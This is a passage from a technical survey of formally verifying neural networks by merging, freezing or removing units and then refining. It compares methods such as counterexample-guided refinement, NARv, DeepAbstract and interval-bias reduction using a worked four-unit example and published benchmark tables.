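Because h1 and h2 are both dec, merging them takes the smaller of each pair of weights and biases. Their weights on u2 are 1 and −1 and their biases are 1 and −2, so the merged unit is ReLU(u1 − u2 − 2), which is the same as h2 and is zero throughout the box. This removes the positive contribution of h1 and leaves the lower bound f ≥ −2m. At (1, 1), where m = 0.6, the bound is −1.2. A verifier run on the two-unit network would therefore report (1, 1) as a counterexample, even though f is 1.95 there.

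The result is worse than the −0.05 from plain interval arithmetic. The merge rule uses only the weights, so it can't account for h2 always being inactive in this box. Applying the exact reduction from the previous section first would remove h2 and make h1 linear. Merging h3 and h4 would then leave one ReLU unit and give a bound of 1.0.

### The refinement loop

A false counterexample doesn't end the attempt. Elboher and colleagues use it to decide which merge to undo, following a scheme from software and hardware verification called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR):

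1. Merge units to obtain a small network.
2. Run a verifier on the small network. If it proves the property, the original network has the property too, and the procedure stops.
3. Otherwise, run the original network on the counterexample. If the original also violates the property there, the counterexample is genuine, and the procedure stops.
4. Otherwise, split a unit off from a merged one and return to step 2.

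Each split gives a network whose output lies between the previous overestimate and the original output. There are finitely many merges to undo, so the loop always finishes if the verifier does. At worst, it ends with the labelled network, which computes the same function as the original.

To choose which unit to split off, Elboher and colleagues run both networks on the false counterexample and compare each original unit with the merged unit that replaced it. They multiply the difference in output by the difference in an incoming weight and pick the unit with the largest product. At (1, 1), h1 outputs 3 and its replacement outputs 0. Counting the bias as a weight on a constant input of 1, the largest difference in weight is also 3, so h1 scores 9. No other unit scores more than 0.01. The loop therefore separates h1 from h2, and the verifier's second run proves the property on three units.

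### Which pairs to merge first

Every merge removes one unit, so Elboher and colleagues prefer the merges that distort the weights least. For each pair of units with the same labels, they find the largest difference between corresponding incoming weights, then merge the pair for which it is smallest. In the four-unit network, this difference is 0.1 for h3 and h4 and 3 for h1 and h2 (again counting biases), so the harmless merge of h3 and h4 comes first.

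They tried two rules for when to stop merging. The first merges until no two units in a layer share both labels, which leaves at most four units per hidden layer. The second draws some sample inputs beforehand and stops as soon as the merged network violates the property on one of them. As printed, the second rule keeps the merge that caused the violation, so the initial verification will fail unless the rule runs out of pairs before finding a violation. Undoing the last merge before starting verification would avoid a wasted run.

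In tests by Elboher and colleagues, merging as far as possible was almost always faster than the sampling rule, which they had expected to be better. The very small networks needed more rounds of refinement, but each round was quick.

### Results from 2019

The tests used the 45 ACAS Xu networks for collision avoidance, which have 300 hidden units each, or 310 counting inputs and outputs. Labelling can raise the 300 hidden units to 1,200 before any merging. The verifier inside the loop was Marabou, a complete verifier built on Reluplex, and Elboher and colleagues compared the loop with Marabou run directly on the original networks. Each query had a limit of 20 hours:

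| | Marabou alone | Marabou with merging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision-avoidance properties solved, of 90 | 35 | 58 |
| Median time where both succeeded | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| Average size of the network that settled the query | 310 | 385 |
| Robustness queries solved, of 900 | 893 | 805 |
| Median time where both succeeded | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |
| Average size of the network that settled the query | 310 | 104.4 |

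The gain was large on the collision-avoidance properties, even though the final networks were bigger than the originals on average. Elboher and colleagues suggest that the final networks were still easier to verify because many units remained merged.

The robustness results are more mixed. Merging made easy queries much faster, but Marabou alone needs only 15 seconds for a typical query, so there is little time to save. The loop also failed on 88 more queries than Marabou alone.

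### How refinement can cost more than a direct proof

If the initial merged network is too coarse, the verifier has to run again after each split. For an ACAS Xu network with 1,200 labelled units, full merging leaves at most 24 hidden units, and recovering all the detail could take 1,176 splits. The original refinement loop starts each verification from scratch.

The last networks in such a sequence can also be harder to verify than the original. Undoing every merge restores the labelled network, in which one original unit may appear as four copies. The copies have the same pre-activation, so they always switch together, but a verifier without this information may treat them as four separate ReLU units.

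Liu, Xing and colleagues found large final networks when they retested the 2019 tool. They gave each query one hour and let every input change by up to a given radius. Their own tool, NARv, has the same loop with Marabou inside:

| | NARv | 2019 tool, stopping by samples | 2019 tool, full merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved of 900, radius 0.01 | 888 | 892 | 884 |
| Solved of 900, radius 0.04 | 886 | 327 | 233 |
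| Final hidden units, radius 0.01 | 271 | 860 | 828 |
| Final hidden units, radius 0.04 | 229 | 884 | 684 |

The original networks have 300 hidden units, so the 2019 tool answered its queries on networks more than twice that size. In this test, the sampling rule also solved more queries than full merging, the opposite of what the 2019 speed comparison suggested.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the average size of 104.4 that Elboher and colleagues reported at the larger radius of 0.1. Different input points, time limits or software versions may explain the gap, but it is a reason to be careful with the speed-ups reported in this line of work, because most of them use the 2019 tool as the baseline.

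### Freezing units as well as merging them

NARv can also remove a unit by replacing its output with a constant, which Liu, Xing and colleagues call freezing. The constant is an upper bound on the output for an inc unit and a lower bound for a dec unit, so the network can still only overestimate. Unlike merging, freezing uses the input set, because the bounds depend on it.

The always-inactive unit h2 can be frozen at 0 with no loss at all. These are the lower bounds on f that different combinations give:

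| Change to the four-unit network | ReLU units left | Lower bound on f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge h3 with h4 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Merge h3 with h4, and h1 with h2 | 2 | −1.2 |
| Freeze h2, merge h3 with h4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Freeze all four | 0 | −0.05 |

Freezing every unit is interval arithmetic. Freezing h2 and merging h3 with h4 are also the first two steps NARv's selection rule picks here. The rule takes the unit whose range has the lowest midpoint, estimates the loss from freezing it and from each possible merge, and chooses the option with the smallest estimated loss.

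Liu, Xing and colleagues also show that the order of merges in adjacent layers matters. Suppose that unit A feeds C with weight 1 and D with weight 0, that B feeds C with weight 0 and D with weight 1, and that all four units are inc. Merging C with D first and then A with B gives a connecting weight of 1 + 1 = 2. Merging A with B first gives max(1, 1) = 1, which is tighter. Undoing merges in the wrong order may also produce a network that no longer overestimates the original, so NARv records the dependencies between steps and undoes a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

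On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units, NARv helped most on the harder queries. There were 25 queries at each radius, with a limit of ten hours per query:

| Largest change per pixel | Marabou alone | NARv with Marabou |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 25 solved, 60 s on average | 25 solved, 100 s |
| 0.03 | 22 solved, 7,085 s | 25 solved, 972 s |
| 0.04 | 15 solved, 17,063 s | 25 solved, 2,458 s |
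| 0.05 | 7 solved, 28,465 s | 20 solved, 8,057 s |

At radius 0.02, the loop took longer than the direct proof. On a 600-unit classifier of colour photographs, NARv solved 34 of 48 queries and Marabou alone solved 16.

### Reusing what earlier rounds ruled out

*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) addresses the repeated work that comes from starting each refinement round from scratch. A branch-and-bound verifier has usually ruled out parts of the search space before it finds a false counterexample in the merged network. Some of those parts stay ruled out after a merged unit is split.

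Suppose the verifier finds that no counterexample has a merged inc unit active, and the next refinement splits this unit into v1 and v2. Then the refined network has no counterexample in which v1 and v2 are both active. If it had one, the merged unit would also be active at that input, because its pre-activation is at least as large as theirs. The merged network's output is at least the refined network's, so it would also exceed the threshold there, contradicting the verifier's finding.

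The verifier therefore stores the rule "v1 and v2 are not both active". Once it assumes that v1 is active, it can set v2 to inactive without exploring the alternative. For a merged dec unit, the rule is instead that v1 and v2 are not both inactive.

The rule holds only under the assumptions the verifier made about other units when it ruled out the case. Elboher, Cohen and Katz require the same assumptions about all units in earlier layers and the other units in the same layer. In later layers, the verifier must have fixed every inc unit as active and every dec unit as inactive.

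The condition on later layers exists because a split can only lower the later inc units and raise the later dec units. An inc unit that is active in the refined network was therefore active in the merged one, but an inactive inc unit may have been active before the split. The condition is demanding and probably limits how often the verifier can use a stored rule.

The test compared the 2019 loop with and without stored rules on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of two hours each:

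| | Without stored rules | With stored rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries that ran out of time | 125 | 102 |
| Solved by this version only | 5 | 28 |
| Faster by more than 5 seconds | 119 | 188 |
| Average number of search states visited | 7.18 | 5.63 |

The improvement is modest. Managing the rules took an average of 82 seconds out of 885. The method also requires changes to the verifier's search, whereas the 2019 loop works with any verifier that returns counterexamples.

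### Raising the threshold

In *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022), Cohen, Elboher and colleagues try to prevent false counterexamples by accounting for the merged network's overestimate. If the merged network's output exceeds the original's by at least d everywhere in the input set, then proving that the merged output never exceeds c + d also proves that the original output never exceeds c.

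They compute d as max(l − u, 0), where l is a lower bound on the merged network's output and u is an upper bound on the original's.

The example has one input x between 20 and 21 and the output 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x). The property is that the output never exceeds 800. Merging the two units gives 7·ReLU(10x), which ranges from 1,400 to 1,470. Every input is then a false counterexample, and the only possible split restores the original network. But the original output is at most 714, so d = 1,400 − 714 = 686 and the new threshold is 800 + 686 = 1,486. The merged network's output stays below this threshold, which proves the property without refinement.

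The trouble is that 714 is already below 800, so the bound u on its own proves the property for the original network. This is true whenever the new threshold changes the outcome:

- If u is above c and l is at most u, then d is zero and the threshold stays the same.
- If u is above c and l is above u, the new threshold is l − (u − c), which is below l. Every input violates it, and every input also violated the old threshold c.

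Raising the threshold this way can therefore remove a false counterexample only if u is at most c, in which case no merged network is needed. Cohen and colleagues don't discuss this. They compared their tool with the 2019 loop but didn't test how many queries the bound u would settle alone.

Their results should be read with that in mind. The limit was two hours per query for ACAS Xu and three days for the three digit classifiers:

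| Networks | Hidden units | Finished, 2019 loop | Finished, raised threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 397 | 851 |
| First digit classifier | 144 | 396 | 576 |
| Second digit classifier | 320 | 230 | 718 |
| Third digit classifier | 224 | 595 | 529 |

Cohen and colleagues attribute the overall gain, from 1,618 finished queries to 2,674, to fewer false counterexamples. A comparison of bounding methods suggests a simpler explanation, that a good upper bound on the original network already settles most of the extra queries. With interval arithmetic supplying l and u, their tool finished 397 ACAS Xu queries, the same number as the 2019 loop. It finished 851 with symbolic intervals, which track how units depend on the inputs, and 833 with DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds.

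Among the ACAS Xu queries that both tools finished, the 2019 loop was faster on 272 and the new tool on 115. But the new tool needed fewer refinement steps on most of the digit queries where the two differed.

The 2019 loop's timeouts are another sign that the baseline is unstable. It timed out on 501 ACAS Xu robustness queries here, but on only 116 of 900 in the residual-reasoning tests, which had the same two-hour limit.

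In the four-unit network, raising the threshold has no effect when the bounds are computed with intervals. After both merges, the merged version of −f is at least 0 and the interval upper bound on −f is 0.05, so d is zero. Comparing the two networks input by input would give a larger gap, because the merged output exceeds −f by at least 1.0 at every point of the box. That would raise the lower bound on f from −1.2 to −0.2, still too low for a proof.

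### Later work

More recent reductions mostly use other merging rules. In *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) describe the reductions from earlier approaches as moderate. Their method replaces a unit with a linear combination of other units instead of a single similar one. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges units with similar ranges, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) refines its merged networks by raising the share of units kept.

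Verifiers that keep the whole network can also use the refinement loop. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats branch and bound as such a loop, with the relaxation of the ReLU units as the coarse model. A false counterexample helps to choose the unit to branch on next. In tests on digit and photograph classifiers, this method produced smaller search trees and faster proofs than established branching rules.

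## Merging units with similar values and carrying the error as an interval

A merging rule that compares only weights misses units that have different weights but nearly equal outputs on the inputs in question. Comparing outputs can find those units, but it then requires a bound on how far their outputs can differ.

### Clustering units by their outputs on data

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) runs the network on a set of sample inputs and records each unit's outputs. It then uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group units in the same layer that have similar outputs. In each group, it keeps the unit closest to the group's average, adds the other units' outgoing weights to that unit's, and deletes the others. If the units in each group always had equal outputs, the next layer would receive the same weighted sums as before.

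Merging units without guarantees can remove many of them. Ashok and colleagues let the test accuracy of digit classifiers fall by at most 1%. In networks with six hidden layers, their method removed 5.7% of the units at 50 per layer, 30.2% at 200 and 61.7% at 1,000. DeepPoly didn't finish on the largest original network within an hour, but it finished on the reduced version in under 21 minutes. DeepPoly's result applies only to the reduced network, so it helps only someone who deploys that network in place of the original.

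To carry a proof back to the original, they widen DeepPoly's bounds on each remaining unit by ε, the distance between its outputs and those of the units it replaced. The next layer's weights multiply this widening, and every later layer with merged units adds more. They tested this on a classifier with six layers of 300 units, for which DeepPoly alone proved 197 of 200 images robust in 48 minutes:

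| Units removed | Images proven for the original | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14.7% | 195 | 36 min |
| 15.3% | 190 | 36 min |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 min |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 min |

In the last row, DeepPoly still proved the reduced network robust for 196 images, so the loss came entirely from the widening. Ladner and Althoff's summary of these results is that 80–90% of the units remain when formal error bounds are required.

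Even with those bounds, the counts in the table are not strictly proofs, because the method measures ε only on the sample inputs and a robustness proof has to cover every input in a region. In the four-unit network, h2, h3 and h4 all output zero at (0.5, 0.5) and at (0.2, 0.2). With these two samples, the method could merge all three into h2 and compute ε = 0. The reduced network would then be h1 alone, which is 2 at the corner (1, 0), where f is 1.05.

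Chau and colleagues describe a trade-off between merging units by their values on sample data and merging them by their weights. In their comparison, merging by values generally preserved accuracy better, but it relies on later inputs resembling the samples. Merging by weights can give guarantees for every input.

### Removing units and keeping their ranges

Ladner and Althoff also merge by values, but they use ranges that hold for every input in the input set. Let B be the units to remove from layer k and R the units that stay. Let I_B be the list of output ranges of the units in B. The reduced network has

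```
layer k:      W_k' = rows R of W_k            b_k' = entries R of b_k
layer k+1:    W_(k+1)' = columns R of W_(k+1)
              b_(k+1)' = b_(k+1) + (columns B of W_(k+1))·I_B
```

The last line uses interval arithmetic, so each bias in layer k+1 becomes an interval that contains every amount the removed units could have contributed.

The soundness proof is short. Take any input in the input set. The units in R have the same incoming weights and biases as before, so they have the same outputs x_R. The outputs x_B of the removed units lie in I_B. The original pre-activations of layer k+1 are

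```
z_(k+1) = W_R·x_R + W_B·x_B + b_(k+1)
```

where W_R and W_B are the two groups of columns. Since W_B·x_B lies in W_B·I_B, the true z_(k+1) is one of the values that the reduced network allows. If every later layer is applied to the whole set of allowed values, the set of final outputs contains the true output. The same argument covers further removals in later layers. If none of the allowed outputs is unsafe, the original network is safe.

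For the four-unit network, removing h3 and h4 leaves f in h1 + h2 + [−1.05, 0]. The table gives the smallest output that the reduced network allows over the box, when h2 (which is always zero) goes too:

| Units replaced by their ranges | ReLU units left | Lower bound on f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| h2 and h3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| h2 and h4 | 2 | 0.45 |
| h2, h3 and h4 | 1 | −0.05 |

The property can be proved after replacing h4, but not after replacing h3 as well. The true minimum is 1.0 throughout, so each replacement only makes the analysis more conservative.

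This is the same loss as in plain interval arithmetic, because a range doesn't record which inputs produce its extreme values. Merging h3 and h4 into a single overestimating unit gave 1.0 in the previous section, because that unit still depended on u1. The chords of the triangle relaxation also gave 1.0, even though they contain no ReLU. The loss here therefore comes from using a constant range as the replacement, which removes the dependence on the inputs.

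### Finding the ranges one layer ahead

The reduction needs a layer's output ranges before it can shrink the layer. Ladner and Althoff verify networks with zonotopes, which describe a set as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. With coefficients s and t, the input box of the four-unit network is u1 = 0.5 + 0.5s and u2 = 0.5 + 0.5t. The pre-activations of h3 and h4 are then 0.5s and 0.5s + 0.05t. The shared coefficient s shows that the two units vary together.

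Zonotopes are more precise than interval arithmetic, but every ReLU unit that can switch between active and inactive adds another vector to cover the error of approximating it by a line. A zonotope for a wide layer is therefore large, and building one just to find out which units to remove would use up the computation that removing them saves.

Their solution is a one-step look-ahead:

1. Put a box around the zonotope for the outputs of the previous layer.
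2. Push the box through the next layer with interval arithmetic to get a range for each unit.
3. Choose the units to remove and put their ranges into the following layer's biases.
4. Push the original zonotope through the units that remain.

The method uses the box only to look ahead one layer and propagates the zonotope itself, so looseness in the look-ahead ranges affects the result only through the removed units. These ranges, which Ladner and Althoff call tight, are tight for the box but not always for the zonotope. Suppose two units in the previous layer always have equal outputs between 0 and 1. The zonotope can represent the fact that their difference is zero, but the box allows any difference from −1 to 1. A unit that computes this difference may then look unsuitable for removal or, if removed, add a wider interval than necessary.

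### Merge buckets

To choose the units, Ladner and Althoff collect them in merge buckets. A bucket has a value y and a tolerance δ, and it contains every unit in the layer whose output range lies within [y − δ, y + δ]. They use two kinds:

- Static buckets sit at values where the activation function levels off. For ReLU there is one, at y = 0. For the sigmoid, an older activation function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, there are two, at 0 and 1.
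- Dynamic buckets sit at the centres of the units' own ranges, and the method uses a bucket only if it contains several units.

A static ReLU bucket with δ = 0 removes exactly the units that the computed ranges show to be always inactive, at no loss.

A merge replaces the whole bucket with one unit of constant output y, plus an error term. The choice of y doesn't affect the result, because the constant contributes W_B·y to the next layer and the error term contributes W_B·(I_B − y), which add up to W_B·I_B. Two units in one bucket therefore cause the same error as two units in different buckets. Removing a unit causes little error if its range is narrow, at most 2δ wide, even if it resembles no other unit. In this respect the method is more like freezing units at constants, as NARv does, than merging pairs by their weights.

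### From a wanted size to a tolerance

The number of units a given δ will remove is hard to predict, so Ladner and Althoff let the user set ρ, the share of units that should remain, and search for δ in each layer. The search multiplies an initial upper limit on δ by ten until the buckets are large enough to leave at most a share ρ of the layer's units. It then bisects the range between the lower and upper limits until the remaining share is close to ρ.

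Verification starts with a very small ρ. If the proof fails, ρ is raised and verification runs again, and at ρ = 1 it uses the original network. Unlike the counterexample-guided loop, the method doesn't need a counterexample to decide what to restore.

In the four-unit network, the static bucket contains h2 at δ = 0, h2 and h3 from δ = 0.5, and h2, h3 and h4 from δ = 0.55. Setting ρ = 25% leaves only h1 and gives −0.05, so the proof fails. Raising ρ to 50% restores h4 and gives 0.5, which proves the property with two units.

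Failed attempts also take time. Ladner and Althoff found that the time for reduction and verification depends mainly on ρ. If it were exactly proportional to ρ, trying 10%, 20% and 30% in turn would take 60% of the time of one run on the original network, and a fourth attempt at 40% would eliminate the saving. For one difficult image of a 6, the proof on a sigmoid network succeeded only once ρ reached 30%.

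### What the tolerance buys in a ReLU network

Ladner and Althoff tested digit classifiers with two, four and six layers of 256 ReLU units, letting each pixel change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.01, the reduced networks kept 5% to 15% of the units on average, mostly in the earlier layers. They sampled 100 correctly classified images for each network, and all the proofs succeeded on the reduced versions.

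A second experiment separates the effect of δ. It used one ReLU and one sigmoid network, both with six layers of 200 units, and a radius of 0.005. The success rate compares the number of images proven on the reduced network with the number proven on the original:

| Tolerance δ | ReLU: units kept | ReLU: success rate | Sigmoid: units kept | Sigmoid: success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 76% | 23.9% | 69% |
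| 0.01 | 55.0% | 100% | 37.0% | 99% |
| 0.005 | 55.7% | 100% | 42.4% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 56.1% | 100% | 51.5% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 56.2% | 100% | 63.8% | 100% |

Raising δ makes the reduced sigmoid network smaller, but fewer proofs succeed. It barely shrinks the ReLU network. Raising δ from 0.01 to 0.1 there reduced the average number of units by less than one, yet a quarter of the proofs failed.

Ladner and Althoff explain that most of the merged ReLU units are always inactive, so the method removes them at any tolerance, and that aggressive merging in early layers can widen the ranges in later layers, so fewer units there qualify for removal. At a radius of 0.001, this effect outweighed the extra merging. A tolerance of δ = 0.1 left 31.4% of the units, with a success rate of 92%, while δ = 0.01 left 28.5%, with a success rate of 100%.

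The number of units kept is therefore a poor measure of conservatism. Two reduced networks of the same size can have very different bounds, because the bounds depend on the widths of the bias intervals and on how later layers amplify them. In an extreme case, another method replaces weights with intervals and can shrink the ACAS Xu networks to ten units in total. Ladner and Althoff point out that its output ranges then have radii of up to 10^17, which are too large to prove the properties of interest.

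The table also suggests that, for fully connected ReLU networks like this one, most of the benefit comes from the exact part of the reduction. The amount of reduction depends more on the network than on the tolerance. At δ = 0.01, the networks with 256 units per layer kept at most about 15% of their units, while this one kept 55% at half the radius.

### Images with large areas of one colour

More units can be merged in convolutional networks because these networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Neighbouring pixels with similar colours therefore produce units with similar values, which need not be near zero. In a convolutional network with sigmoid units, dynamic buckets merged many units, while static buckets merged hardly any. The automatic search reduced three convolutional ReLU networks for small colour photographs to about 10% of their size on average,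 at a radius of 0.01.

The same idea can shrink the input. Ladner and Althoff put two layers that copy the image unchanged in front of the network, then reduce those layers. For a digit classifier with sigmoid units, an average of 28 of the 784 input dimensions remained in the zonotope, and the others became intervals. The average time, including the reduction, fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

### Reusing a reduced network while splitting

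A network reduced for one input set is also valid for every subset of it, because the removed units stay within the same ranges. Ladner and Althoff therefore reduce the network once and reuse it for all the pieces when their search splits the input set. On an ACAS Xu property, the reduced network had 61% of the original units, and the average time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds.

They also reused a reduced controller in a simulated quadrotor that was settling at a target height. They computed it for a set 1.5 times as large as the range of states at that moment and used it for 60% of the remaining control steps. Whenever the range of states left this larger set, the verifier went back to the original controller.

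If the verifier splits the input set to tighten a bound but reuses the reduced network, the intervals in the biases don't shrink with the pieces, because they were computed for the whole set. For example, when [0, 0.5] and [0, 0.55] replace h3 and h4 in the four-unit network, the piece containing (0, 0) has the lower bound 1 − 1.05 = −0.05 however finely the verifier splits the box, so the search never finishes. Recomputing the ranges after a single split at u1 = 0.5 proves the property, as in the first section. A search that reuses a reduced network may therefore be incomplete unless it can recompute the ranges or restore units.

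### Choosing units by the error they add

Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, keep the interval biases but replace the buckets with a direct measure of error. They score each unit by the total width that removing it adds to the biases of the next layer, which is the width of the unit's output range times the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights. They then remove every unit whose score is at most a chosen threshold.

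Because the scores add up, no other choice of the same number of units in that layer would add less total width. In the four-unit network, the scores are 0 for h2, 0.5 for h3, 0.55 for h4 and 2 for h1. If the outgoing weight of h3 were −10 instead of −1, its score would be 5 and the rule would remove it last. A bucket at zero would still take h3 before h4, because bucketing doesn't use outgoing weights. But the total width in the next layer is only a proxy for the error at the output, because a wide interval adds no output error if it reaches a unit that stays inactive.

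Zhang and Xu reduce the network to make it practical to use hybrid zonotopes, which can describe the output set of a ReLU network exactly but grow with the number of units. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope with additional coefficients that may only be −1 or 1, and with linear equations that link the coefficients. A second setting determines which of the remaining unstable units are described exactly and which are described by the triangle relaxation. With both settings at zero, the computed output set is exact.

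The reduction left 3,295 of a photograph classifier's 62,464 units at a pixel radius of 0.001 and 3,812 at 0.01. Reducing the network and calculating its output set took 3.19 seconds on average. Zhang and Xu describe this as a 90% reduction in each layer, but at the larger radius the last hidden layer kept 269 of its 512 units. They give no success rate for this network, so the result shows that the calculation is fast but doesn't establish that its bounds are tight enough for a proof. REDNet's exact reduction left 6,495 units in a classifier of the same size at a radius of about 0.0078, so much of the saving may be possible without introducing any error.

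They did measure success on two digit classifiers, using 1,000 images. The perturbation lets every pixel brighter than a threshold take any value in a dark range. These are the results for the larger classifier:

| Perturbation | Reduction with hybrid zonotopes | α-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest | 86.5% proven, 0.81 s | 86.5% proven, 0.32 s |
| Middle | 80.5% proven, 1.42 s | 80.4% proven, 0.41 s |
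| Largest | 68.8% proven, 3.60 s | 66.7% proven, 0.66 s |

The gain is about two percentage points at the largest perturbation, and the running time is more than five times as long. Zhang and Xu didn't run hybrid zonotopes on the unreduced classifiers, so it is unknown how much the reduction itself contributes.

### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are complicated programs and sometimes contain bugs. Some of them therefore output a proof that a smaller, independent program can check. These proofs can be very large, because they record every case that the search had to split, and the verifiers that produce them don't support network reduction. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes to divide the proof into two parts:

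- a proof that the reduced network has the property
- a proof that, if the reduced network has the property, the original has it too

Marabou can produce the first part once the interval biases are encoded in a form it accepts. One encoding replaces the equation for a pre-activation with two inequalities, one for each end of the bias interval. Another adds an input that feeds the unit with weight 1 and can take any value in the interval.

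The second part follows the soundness argument layer by layer. The checker confirms that the reduced weight matrices are the originals with the correct rows and columns removed, and that each new interval equals W_B·I_B. This takes far less work than a search, so the checker can use exact arithmetic and avoid the rounding errors that Murray exploited.

The worked example shows why such checks are useful. Three hidden units with output ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] feed the output with weights 1, 1 and −5, so removing them adds [−0.55, −0.45] to the output's bias. But the encoding for Marabou gives the new input the range [−0.05, 0.45], which is the range stated for the final output. At the target input, the original network outputs 0.2, while the encoded network can only output 0.6 or more. A proof about the encoded network would therefore not cover the original. Besides checking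 each part of the proof, a checker has to compare the intervals in the encoding with those in the reduction.

The proposal has no measured gain so far. It leaves the implementation, and the measurements of proof size and checking time, to future work.

### Explanations from coarse to fine

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* applies the reduction to explaining classifications, a task that needs many proofs about the same input. An explanation is a set of pixels that is sufficient for the predicted class, meaning that if these pixels keep their values, the class stays the same however the other pixels change within a given radius. The set is minimal if removing any one pixel makes it insufficient.

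The standard method starts with all the pixels and tries to drop them one at a time. Each attempt is a verification query, so a digit image with 784 pixels needs 784 queries. The new method first runs each query on a heavily reduced network. If the proof succeeds, the method drops the pixel. If it fails, the method follows the counterexample-guided loop from the previous section. It keeps the pixel if the counterexample is genuine, and otherwise raises ρ and repeats the query.

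Early queries let only a few pixels vary, so the ranges are narrow and a coarse network is often enough. The queries get harder as more pixels become free, so the method doesn't lower ρ once it has had to raise it.

Both methods end with the same minimal set if they run to the end. These are the average times over 100 images:

| Images | Original network | With reduction | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
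| Handwritten digits | 208 s | 122 s | 41% |
| Small colour photographs | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 36% |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 56% |

The reduction also leads to smaller explanations when time is limited. After 100 seconds on a digit image, the average explanation had 204 pixels with the reduction and 409 without it. Keeping ρ fixed gave larger explanations, with 507 pixels at 10%, 286 at 50% and 373 at 90%. At 10% the reduced network is too coarse to justify dropping many pixels, and at 90% each query takes too long.

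## Replacing the network with a smaller one and bounding the difference

The reductions described so far build the smaller network by deleting or merging the original's units. The smaller network g can also come from ordinary training, pruning or an optimisation program, and its weights need not resemble those of the original network f. A proof only requires a number ε such that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the input set.

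### Transferring a margin

Suppose f is a single margin and the property is f > 0. As in the first section, the property holds if g stays above ε over the whole input set. If g is at or below −ε at some input, f is at or below zero there, so the input is a counterexample. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown".

One-sided merging needs no ε for a proof, but the verifier then has to check every counterexample on the original network.

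If f and g output class scores instead, and each score of g is within ε of the same score of f, the margin between two classes can differ by up to 2ε. With ε = 0.1, a margin of 0.3 on g guarantees a margin of only 0.1 on f. If ε bounds the Euclidean distance between the two score vectors, the margin can differ by at most √2·ε.

For the four-unit network, take a replacement with a single ReLU:

```
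g = u1 + u2 + 1 − 2·ReLU(u1 − 0.5)
```

On the box, f equals u1 + u2 + 1 − h3 − h4, so f − g = h3 − h4. The pre-activations of h3 and h4 differ by 0.05 − 0.1u2, which is at most 0.05 in absolute value, and ReLU never enlarges a difference, so ε = 0.05. The smallest value of g is 1.0, at (0, 0) and (1, 0), so f ≥ 0.95. The true minimum of f is 1.0, so this bound is too low by exactly ε.

### Choosing the weights with a semidefinite program

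Drummond and colleagues compute g and its error bound together. The user decides how many layers and units g should have. A semidefinite program then chooses the weights and biases of g and minimises a weighted sum of γx and γ in the bound

```
|f(x) − g(x)|²  ≤  γx·|x|² + γ        for every x in a given box
```

For a margin proof, ε is the square root of the largest value of the right-hand side over the box. The γx term can dominate when the box is large. On the interval [−10, 10], |x|² reaches 100, so a γx of 0.01 allows an error of 1 at the ends.

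The proof has the same form as the semidefinite bounds discussed earlier. Let y stand for the outputs of the units of f and q for the outputs of the units of g. The program looks for multipliers and weights such that, for all x, y and q,

```
|f − g|² − γx·|x|² − γ + B(x) + R(x, y, q)  ≤  0
```

Here B is a weighted sum of products (x_i − l_i)·(u_i − x_i), one for each input with range [l_i, u_i], and R is a weighted sum of ReLU relations for both networks. R also includes relations that pair a unit of f with a unit of g, such as y_i·(q_j − p_j) ≥ 0, where p_j is the pre-activation of unit j of g. B and R are nonnegative for real inputs in the box, so the squared error can't exceed the bound.

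### Products of unknowns

In ordinary verification the weights are known, and the program looks only for multipliers. Here the weights of g are unknown too, and the multipliers multiply them. Take one unit of g, q = ReLU(a·x + c), where the program has to choose a and c. With multiplier t, the equation for this unit contributes

```
t·q·(a·x + c − q)  =  q·(ta·x + tc − t·q)
```

The products ta and tc make the problem bilinear, so it is linear in either the weights or the multipliers when the other is fixed, but it isn't convex in both together.

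Treating A = ta and C = tc as the unknowns makes the expression linear in A, C and t. Once the solver has found them, a = A/t and c = C/t, provided t isn't zero.

This reformulation would be exact if each weight were multiplied by only one multiplier. But the inequality q ≥ a·x + c has its own multiplier, s, which produces the product sa. In the new unknowns, sa equals (s/t)·A, which is nonlinear again. Drummond and colleagues therefore fix the ratio s/t in advance, and they do the same for the relations y_i·(q_j − p_j) ≥ 0. This makes the program convex, but those multipliers can no longer vary freely. They acknowledge that the program finds only local optima and that the error bounds become more conservative. They say they set the ratios to zero in their examples, which drops these relations altogether, although an appendix gives a different choice.

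The accepted version of the method is the one to implement, because it corrects an error in the 2021 preprint. In an appendix to the preprint, Drummond and colleagues allow any matrix of multipliers for the equations y_i·(z_i − y_i) = 0, where z_i is the pre-activation of unit i. An off-diagonal entry would add a product such as y_1·(z_2 − y_2), which is −1 rather than 0 when y_1 = 1 and z_2 = −1. The accepted version requires a diagonal matrix, which excludes these products.

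### Two small examples

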